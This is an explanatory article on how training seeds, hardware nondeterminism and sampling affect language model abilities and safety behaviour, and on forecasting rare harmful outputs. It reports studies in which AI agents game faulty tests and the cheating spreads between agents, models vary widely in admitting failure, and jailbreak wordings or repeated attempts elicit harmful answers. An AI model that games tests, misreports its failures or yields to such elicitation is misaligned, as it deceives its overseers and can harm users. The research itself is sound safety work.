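Two training recipes can be easy to distinguish on one measure and impossible to distinguish on another. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models learn better after a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets. The researchers trained 3-billion-weight models with and without the warm-up from three seeds. Without it, average scores on ten tests were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The warm-up added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, far more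 than the differences between seeds. On a grammar test, the scores without the warm-up ranged over 1.6 points, and the warm-up changed them by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points, so an experiment with only one seed could have suggested that the warm-up harmed grammar or that it helped, depending on the seed.

Agrusa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two recipes for training in low-precision arithmetic. The new recipe lowered the training loss by about 0.36% in the larger model and 0.24% in the smaller one, several times the variation between repeats. But the difference in test scores between recipes was larger than the range over three repeats in only two of twelve comparisons.

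Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used models trained on 25 data mixtures to look for a way to identify tests that separate recipes well. For each test, they divided the largest gap in score between any two models by the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, after scaling both by the average score. On tests with a higher ratio, small models more often ranked a pair of mixtures in the same order as models with a billion weights. The ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between tests in how often the rankings agreed.

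A ratio well above 1 does not prove that the recipes differ. If 25 recipes were identical and their scores varied only by chance, the highest and lowest scores would still be about 3.9 standard deviations apart on average.

Heineman and colleagues measured noise over checkpoints because this requires only one run. To check this method, they trained 20 models with a billion weights each, ten that differed in their initial weights and ten that differed in data order. Tests that were noisy over the last checkpoints were generally also noisy between runs, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. This supports using checkpoints to compare how noisy tests are, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are the same size. The late checkpoints of a run also share the same earlier training, so their scores may vary little even if the whole run is an outlier.

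Researchers still often pretrain each recipe only once. *SPICE* (November 2026), a study of distributed pretraining, does so to save compute and reports loss to two decimal places. It cites related work on models with 134 million weights, in which the standard deviation over four seeds was as high as 0.011. With that spread, single runs of two equally good recipes would differ by more than 0.01 about half the time. With the 0.0027 measured for the OpenEuroLLM model, they would do so less than 1% of the time. A researcher with one run of each recipe cannot tell from the final losses which spread is closer to the truth.

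## When runs of one recipe end with different abilities or behaviour

Two runs of one recipe can have the same loss and the same test score but treat some kinds of input in opposite ways. For example, a model learning to turn English statements into questions could change "The cat can chase the birds that will sing" to "Can the cat chase the birds that will sing?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Both rules work for this sentence, but with "The cat that can't swim will run", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Can't the cat that swim will run?", while the second gives the correct "Will the cat that can't swim run?"

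Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models from scratch on questions for which both rules give the same answer, along with statements to copy. Some of these statements had a structure that encourages the main-clause rule, which is the correct one. A model that learns either rule scores about 100% on test questions like the ones in training. On questions that separate the rules, a model scores 100% if it learned the main-clause rule and 0% if it learned the other. When 90% of the copied statements encouraged the main-clause rule, most of the 80 seeds of a six-layer model scored 100% on these questions but some scored 0%, a difference that their scores on the ordinary test would not have revealed.

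### Averages that describe no run

Suppose 70% of a recipe's runs score 10% on some test and the other 30% score 90%. The average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 34%, with a standard deviation of about 37 points, but no run scores near 34%. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put more than half its probability between 20% and 80%, where there are no runs, and 18% below zero. A more useful forecast would give the chance that a run lands in the upper group and the typical score within each group.

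*When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) reports a result close to this. GRPO is a popular form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. It samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards. The researchers used it to train a model with 3 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle where the player reaches a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. With plain GRPO, the runs from two of the four seeds ended at 7.7% accuracy and the other two at 43 to 47%, for an average of 26.4%.

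Mixtures like this can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the share of successful runs is 30% for a small model, 45% for a medium one and 60% for a large one, while the two possible scores stay at 10% and 90%. The average score rises steadily, from 34% to 46% to 58%, but the median stays at 10% for the first two sizes and then jumps to 90%. If someone trains only one model of each size, the score will rise by 80 points between the small and medium models with probability 0.7 × 0.45 = 31.5%, fall by 80 points with probability 0.3 × 0.55 = 16.5%, and otherwise stay the same.

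### Smooth odds behind sudden jumps

Some abilities of language models, called emergent abilities, seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Researchers disagree about why. One view is that a model needs a certain capacity to learn such an ability at all. Another is that the jumps in performance come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Zhao and colleagues propose that the probability of learning the ability changes smoothly with size, and that the jumps appear because people usually train only one model of each size.

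To test this, they trained models to add long numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. The training examples had lengths of up to 35, and the test examples had a length of 40. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually across the same sizes. One could easily find a seed whose scores leapt from one size to the next and another whose scores climbed steadily.

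The one real threshold was at three layers, where a group of highly successful models abruptly appeared. Models with two layers rarely succeeded. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the capacity needed.

All-or-nothing scoring could itself produce two groups. If a model gets each of 40 digits right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit, this rises to 67%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a score that changes continuously. For each test sum they took the loss on the digit that the model predicted worst, and then averaged over sums:

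error = average over test sums of (largest loss on any one token)

The runs still formed two groups.

Separating the chance of success from the quality of successful runs also explained why average accuracy first fell and then rose as models got wider in a task that involved counting from one number to another. Across 250 seeds for each size, the successful runs got better with each increase in width, but the share of runs that succeeded fell before rising again.

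Zhao and colleagues could not afford to pretrain large models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of finished language models, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They did this 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the model with half a billion weights, the results depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture:

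- At 5%, most copies scored close to zero.
- At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more.
- Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher.

Random guessing would score 25%, so the models near zero were failing to give a valid multiple-choice answer. The split is therefore mostly between models that learned the format of the test, a narrower ability than general knowledge, and models that did not. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of ordinary training loss across the same 80 copies had one smooth peak.

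These copies are only a stand-in for independent runs, because they share all their other pretrained weights. Full pretraining runs could differ more, or less if longer training gave every run time to learn the format.

### When an ability appears during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used all five sizes of the ten-seed Pythia models described earlier to find when each run learned a skill. In one task, the model sees a sequence, then a copy of it with the last item missing, and has to supply that item. They counted the skill as learned at the first saved checkpoint where the model's most likely prediction was the right token.

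All ten seeds learned the task at 160 million and 410 million weights, but some smaller models never did. Among the runs that learned it, learning time varied a lot between seeds, though larger models were faster on average. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, each of which sets how much weight to give to earlier tokens. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly just before the jump, but just after it, one attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. To test whether this mattered, the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, without changing its other weights. This recovered most of the improvement. Because the two checkpoints were at most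 1,000 steps apart, the experiment shows that attention was the last part of the skill to develop. Other parts may have developed long before.

Artificial tasks gave more direct evidence that finding the right pattern is the slow part of learning. In one task, every output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, and the model had to discover which three. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the model found the right three for another output bit. With different seeds, the model found them in different orders and at different times. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right bits, the model learned almost immediately.

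Random timing would explain why success probabilities change smoothly. Suppose a model that hasn't yet learned a skill has a 1% chance of learning it in every 1,000 steps. After 143,000 steps, the length of the Pythia runs, the share of runs with the skill is 1 − 0.99¹⁴³, or about 76%. If a larger model has a 2% chance per 1,000 steps, the share is 94%, though each finished network either has the skill or lacks it. If timing is random, a forecast for an ability near its threshold depends on how long the run lasts, and a forecast that starts at 76% should fall at each checkpoint where the model still lacks the skill.

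This can't fully explain two-peaked results. In the grammar experiment, the networks that scored 0% had learned a different rule that fitted every training question, so more training might not have raised their scores.

### Refusals across 150 models

The same questions arise for safety-relevant behaviour. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much a model's refusals depend on its pretraining data, the particular pretraining run, and the safety training that follows. They started with billion-weight models that another group had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds for each. The training was otherwise the same, so each dataset amounts to a separate recipe. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 25 × 3 × 2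 = 150 models.

Each model responded 20 times to every prompt in a fixed set, which gave a profile of how often it refused each one. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the profiles of every pair of models. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so they corrected for this noise:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the raw correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how well each model's profile would match a second set of responses from the same model.

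| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same recipe, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. A correlation of 0.779 is still high, so the models share much of their profiles. The run accounts for far more of the variation between them than the data does.

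The researchers also pretrained one model twice more from its original seed. These reruns used the same initial weights and data order, but ran on different hardware and without exact control of the order of arithmetic. Models from the three same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds of that recipe. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap in correlation between models from separate runs and models from a shared run. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

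Jordan found that a tiny change early in the training of image classifiers has almost the same effect as a new seed, and this result extends that finding to a safety behaviour. It also limits what a forecaster gains from knowing the seed, unless the run uses deterministic arithmetic. But the evidence comes from only three runs of one seed, and the reported intervals account for variation between prompts but not between runs.

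Two models' profiles would correlate perfectly even if one model refused every prompt ten percentage points less often than the other, so Chang and colleagues analysed each model's average rate separately. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate (95% interval 12 to 70%), the pretraining run within a recipe for 32% (16 to 59%), and the post-training seed for 19% (11 to 37%). These intervals are very wide.

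Taking the central figures at face value, knowing the recipe's average in advance still leaves a forecaster with 51% of the variance, so the standard deviation shrinks by only about 29%. The forecaster can do much better once pretraining is over. Safety-training the finished base model once gives an excellent guide to which prompts a second copy would refuse after the same training, and leaves only about 19% of the variance in the average refusal rate.

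### Whether a model admits failure

The choice of seed had a much larger effect on a behaviour that Feng, Goodman and colleagues studied in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026). They started with models that already tended to admit it when they had failed to solve a Countdown puzzle. They trained these models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions, and counted how often the trained models admitted their failures.

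| What differed between runs | Runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (Qwen, 1.5 billion weights) | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| Seed (OLMo, 1 billion) | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Rounding errors only (Qwen, 1.5 billion) | 6 | 33–46% | 19–85% |
| Seed (Qwen, 32 billion) | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

In the first group, the average rate of admitting failure fell only slightly, from 68% before this training to 63% after it. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the training had little effect on honesty about failure.

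These runs probably did not fall into two tight groups. Their rates had a standard deviation of 0.189. An even spread between the lowest and highest rates would give about 0.186, while two equal clusters at the ends would give about 0.32. So a large difference between runs doesn't always mean that each run either has a trait or lacks it.

In the rounding experiment, the researchers kept the seed and data the same and changed only how the computer divided each batch into smaller pieces. In exact arithmetic, this would not change the gradient. When they repeated a run without changing the division, they got identical results all five times.

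The outcome could also remain open halfway through training. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 of 300 and continued from it ten times, changing only the random numbers used to sample the model's answers. The ten continuations ended with rates between 11% and 88%. This was the widest range among eight such tests, and the typical standard deviation within a test was 10 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, a model's own answers become its training data, so an early difference in those answers can affect the rest of training.

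Feng and colleagues think the spread is large because the reward neither encourages nor discourages admitting failure. They tested this with the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question." When the training examples included the phrase but gave no rule for when to use it, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When they added a marker to each prompt that determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

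A penalty on drifting away from the starting model, applied only to answers that were wrong but in the correct format, also helped. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, it reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089. This was partly because the penalty slowed learning, but unpenalised models at the same average level of skill had a standard deviation of 0.139, so the penalty seems to have had a further effect. In the 7-billion-weight model, it reduced the spread from 0.28 to 0.09 across 19 pairs of runs, and the penalised models also solved slightly more puzzles.

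Smaller tests with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, showed less spread. In the 7- and 32-billion-weight models, the share of puzzles solved also varied more, so the contrast between a stable skill and an unstable behaviour was weaker. The tasks were artificial, and Feng and colleagues do not estimate how common the problem is in deployed systems.

### When the seed matters more than the experiment

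Differences between seeds can easily exceed the effect an experiment is meant to measure. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. One reward depended only on correct decisions, and the other added a bonus if the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They trained with three seeds for each reward, then measured this dependence in the trained models.

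| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| With the reasoning bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

The second pair of runs suggests that the bonus had a large benefit, and the third suggests that it did harm. All six values were statistically significant when the researchers treated test items as the unit of analysis, but this does not establish that another run with the same reward would give a similar result.

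In *LocusRL* (2026), a change to the reward of an agent that plays Connect Four had an average effect on its win rate of −0.24 percentage points over seven seeds, but the effects for individual seeds ranged from −17.22 to +16.67 points. Each effect came from comparing 180 games with another 180. If the games were independent, luck would give a standard error of only about 5 points, so some of the runs probably did end with stronger or weaker players.

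Fine-tuning on fixed examples can be just as variable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study of models trained to reason in Greek, reports accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% for three seeds of one configuration. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions. The weakest run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

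Other results from the same three runs varied little. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. Behaviour was stable while accuracy varied, the reverse of what Feng and colleagues found. Both findings fit the idea that training most reliably reproduces what it specifies most clearly. Every reasoning example in the Greek training data showed the model which language to use.

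In some studies the seed mattered very little. *WinDOM* (2026) repeated GRPO with three seeds on a model that locates items on a computer screen, and the results differed by at most 0.9 points on any of three tests. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-weight model to carry out machine-learning tasks, and three seeds with an ordinary reward gave success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. Its own training method raised the average by 20.8 points on familiar kinds of task, more than seed variation could explain. In each study, all the runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and the researchers measured the skill that the reward was meant to improve. These conditions favour reproducibility but don't guarantee it, as the Countdown runs that split between 7.7% and 45% show.

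A change of seed can also alter the size of an effect without altering its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness scores rose substantially in every fine-tuning run, across five seeds. In the most extreme case, the final score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

Many safety studies don't repeat runs, so they can't check either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly more widely. It tested 104 combinations of eight models and 13 datasets, with one seed each because more would have taken too much compute. The researchers point out that their error bars leave out variation between runs. Patterns that recur across many combinations, such as an increase in deception, are less likely to be caused by this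 variation, but the difference between any two particular combinations might come from the seeds.

### What happens in larger models

The best evidence for two-peaked outcomes comes from very small models, because training larger ones hundreds of times would take too much compute. Larger models learn a given simple skill more reliably. With 10% MMLU questions, for example, the Qwen copies with half a billion weights split into two groups, while those with 1.5 billion all learned the format. This might suggest that two-peaked results disappear with scale.

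The grammar experiment is a counterexample. Three-layer models formed a single group at around 70% because they were too small to learn either rule consistently. Only the six-layer models split into two groups, each always following a different rule. Larger models may also be barely able to learn some harder skills, and their runs could divide on those skills as small models' runs do on copying and counting. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to more sophisticated abilities or to models with more than a billion weights.

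The correlation between refusal profiles from different pretraining seeds shows no clear trend over the model sizes tested. In one recipe, it was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at a billion. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that eight models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly in benchmark accuracy even when they saw the same data in the same order, although their loss-based scores were relatively stable. At 3 billion weights, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that their warm-up on artificial text improved word-for-word recall with two seeds and slightly worsened it with a third.

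Full pretraining runs with many seeds are rare beyond that size. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of about 15,000 GPU-hours for one run of a 7-billion-weight model. Repeating the addition experiment's 200 seeds at that size would take about 3 million GPU-hours and measure the odds for only one recipe.

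## Forecasting the behaviour of deployed models

Once a model is trained, a forecaster can test it directly and doesn't need to estimate how outcomes vary across training seeds. Its weights are fixed, so if it refuses a certain kind of request 30% of the time, the variation must come from how the software chooses words, the hardware it runs on, or differences between the requests.

### Probabilities the model supplies

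A language model calculates a score zᵢ for every possible next token i. The software converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues' *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), the two most likely tokens at one point were "know" (49.75%) and "have" (43.91%). If those are the probabilities at T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 changes them to about 56% and 44%. At T = 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, here "know".

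The probabilities of a model's next tokens are easy to justify because the program defines them, just as training code defines the distribution of starting weights. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But a behaviour such as refusing can occur in far too many texts to add up their probabilities, so researchers usually generate many answers and count how often it occurs.

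Users can't always turn this sampling off. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) used OpenAI models to grade 23 students' work five times. With GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, only 13% of students got the same total every time. With GPT-4.1, which allowed a temperature of 0, 65% did.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. This produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight.

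The differences arise because a server processes each request in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The batch size determines how GPU routines divide up long sums. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* that a GPU may split a sum between two processors when only one request is waiting, but compute it all on one processor when four are. As in training, adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result.

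Usually the difference has no effect, because one token is well ahead of the rest. But if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks first. When Yuan and colleagues' model ran in a different configuration, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for every later step, so the two texts can diverge.

Training runs can differ because of atomic adds, but a language model normally uses none when it generates text. If a server received the same requests in the same batches, it would give exactly the same answers. Users see variation because the batches also depend on other people's requests, which they don't control.

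In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged almost immediately after the first difference. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports the same pattern inside a model. The distance between the internal states of two runs shrank while their tokens matched, then jumped when one token differed. Choosing a token acts like rounding, which hides small differences until one is large enough to change which token is chosen.

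Besides batch size, reused calculations and number formats can change a model's answer to the same request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone and found that answers could still change when the server reused stored calculations. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared two 16-bit number formats on identical hardware and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different texts, depending on the model and test. Numerical differences also affect answers sampled at higher temperatures. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), they barely change token probabilities near 0 or 1 but can noticeably shift those between 0.2 and 0.8.

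Average scores are often much steadier than individual answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated 6,596 maths questions at temperature 0 with four models. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or the reverse, about equally in each direction. If 2% of results change, and each change is independent and equally likely to go either way, the total score typically moves by less than 0.2 percentage points.

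Scores vary more when a model reasons at length and when the test is small. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on competition mathematics in 12 configurations that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of an answer typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both figures were zero.

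The 0.8% frequency of "New York City" in the Feynman test therefore depends on how often the server's load changed the outcome of a near tie, and is not a probability computed by the model. A busier or quieter server might give a different percentage.

### The cost of exact repetition

Thinking Machines wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman texts generated with them were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the new routines, and 42 with the new routines after the attention routine was improved. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a popular serving program, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

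How much repeatability slows generation depends heavily on the workload. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then checks it in batches of fixed size and redoes any part that fails. In a test on large models, Zhao and colleagues measured 19.4 milliseconds per generation step with standard routines and 88.4 with routines whose results don't depend on batch size. Their system, CoRun, which pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries, took 32.6 milliseconds.

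Other developers report much less overhead. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report describes the overhead of its repeatable text generation as negligible, and *Detent* (2026) reports near-standard speed. As with training, exact repetition generally requires the same hardware and software.

### A one-in-a-million behaviour

Suppose each query independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing some harmful answer. The chance of at least one such answer in n queries is

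1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.000001 and n = 1,000,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. The expected number of harmful answers is one, but there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. A footnote in Angell, Singhal and colleagues' *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the probability of at least one as approximately 1, but that is the expected number. After three million queries, the probability reaches 95%.

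If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million, a developer who tests 1,000 queries has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. If none of the 1,000 answers is harmful, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which would allow up to about 3,000 harmful answers per million queries.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Counting harmful answers discards information, because two queries that both got harmless answers may have had very different chances of getting a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this chance for each query and call it the elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small sample to predict the highest value in a much larger sample.

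Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in samples, suggests that for many distributions −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger n.

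For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each factor of ten, one query in 10,000 will exceed 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. The forecaster would then expect a deployment with 100,000 queries to include one with about a 1.7% chance of a harmful answer, even though every test query had a much lower chance.

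Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using generated queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

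The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

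In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and counted any that contained a key term for the substance. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. This is encouraging because a model can express harmful information in many ways, not only in one fixed sentence.

Generating enough answers to measure small elicitation probabilities is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer x by how likely the original model was to produce it:

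estimate = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

Here p and q are the probabilities of x under the original and altered models, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. If half of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would usually produce no harmful ones.

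Angell and colleagues also found that a single test at temperature 0 can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests at temperature 0. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Wording also mattered. For another model, Phi-4, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

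A forecast for a deployed model therefore needs a good sample of what people will ask. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude. A service that answers billions of queries may need a much longer extrapolation, which nobody can check in advance.

### When queries are not independent

The 63% figure also assumes that the forecaster knows the model's rate, which may be uncertain before training. Suppose 99% of a recipe's runs produce models that never show the behaviour, while 1% produce models that show it once in 10,000 queries. The average rate is still one in a million. But if the developer trains one model and deploys it for a million queries, the chance of seeing the behaviour is about 1%, and if it appears, it will appear about 100 times. All copies of a deployed model share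 the same weights, so they also share whatever was unusual about the run that produced them.

Agents can also influence one another directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated by writing such code.

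Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 planted agents that always submitted honest code. The other 191 agents could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

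If a forecaster assumed that each of the 191 agents had an independent 7% chance of cheating, they would expect about 13 cheaters and consider more than 25 very unlikely. A 30% rate would mean about 57 cheaters.

The comparison between neighbours doesn't prove that cheating spread, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may also lead its neighbours to cheat. Other experiments in the series provide stronger evidence because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. When the shared record contained one cheat marked as accepted, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

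The effect did not appear with every model or problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Warnings from the honest agents limited cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

Imitation doesn't change the chance that at least one agent starts misbehaving on its own, but it can greatly increase the number that follow. If each case directly causes R more on average, and R is below 1, one spontaneous case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including the first. That is two cases if R = 0.5 and ten if R = 0.9. If R is above 1, a single case can spread through much of the network. R can't be estimated by testing agents one at a time.

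### Sensitivity in groups of agents

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, set up committees of five AI agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then made a recommendation. On fully deterministic hardware, repeating a discussion gave an identical result. When the researchers changed the wording or formatting of the question without changing its meaning, the committees' average preferences moved apart over the rounds, and their final recommendation often changed.

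Committees that ran on commercial services at temperature 0 also diverged, even with identical prompts. For one health-policy question, the gap between discussions grew exponentially at a rate of 0.022 to 0.095 per round, depending on the committee's make-up. This is enough to multiply the gap by about 1.5 to 5 between rounds 3 and 20. Shimao and colleagues do not claim that this is strictly chaos. Letting agents see only the last three arguments instead of the last 15 reduced the growth in all four scenarios tested, which suggests that reusing earlier arguments is part of the cause.

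Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for the points where such discussions split. They nudged a model's internal state at selected tokens and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. It changed in 11.8% of trials where the leading tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one token was far ahead. Some of the nudges were very large, and without the two largest sizes the rate at near ties was 3.7%. The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion, and three led to a different decision. Because they followed only texts that had changed, the result doesn't show how often a near tie would alter a decision in ordinary use.

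Some properties of a group of agents may be predictable even when each conversation is not. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) studied agents that had to agree on a name. For one model, the time they took to agree did not measurably change across a 40-fold range of temperatures. Another model's results varied from seed to seed because early choices affected later ones.

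### When use changes the forecast

People's queries also depend on the model's earlier answers. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a wording that produces a harmful answer 20% of the time. That wording then produces harmful answers to one query in 50,000 overall. If someone posts the wording online and its share rises to one query in 100, the rate becomes one in 500, although the weights have not changed. Someone who gets a refusal can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

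Agents can carry the effects of earlier work into new tasks. After Vaid's agents had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the shared record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first problem had also come with an empty record. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a shared memory or a later model's training data.

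Updating a model changes its weights, so estimates of rare behaviours in the old version may not apply to the new one. Forecasts can also prompt developers to change a model. If they block a harmful behaviour because it was forecast, its absence is not evidence that the forecast was wrong.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities during deployment. Developers could use the highest value among recent queries to judge how close the model is to producing a harmful answer, and revise the forecast as people's queries change.

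## Building a forecast from few runs, and how it can fail

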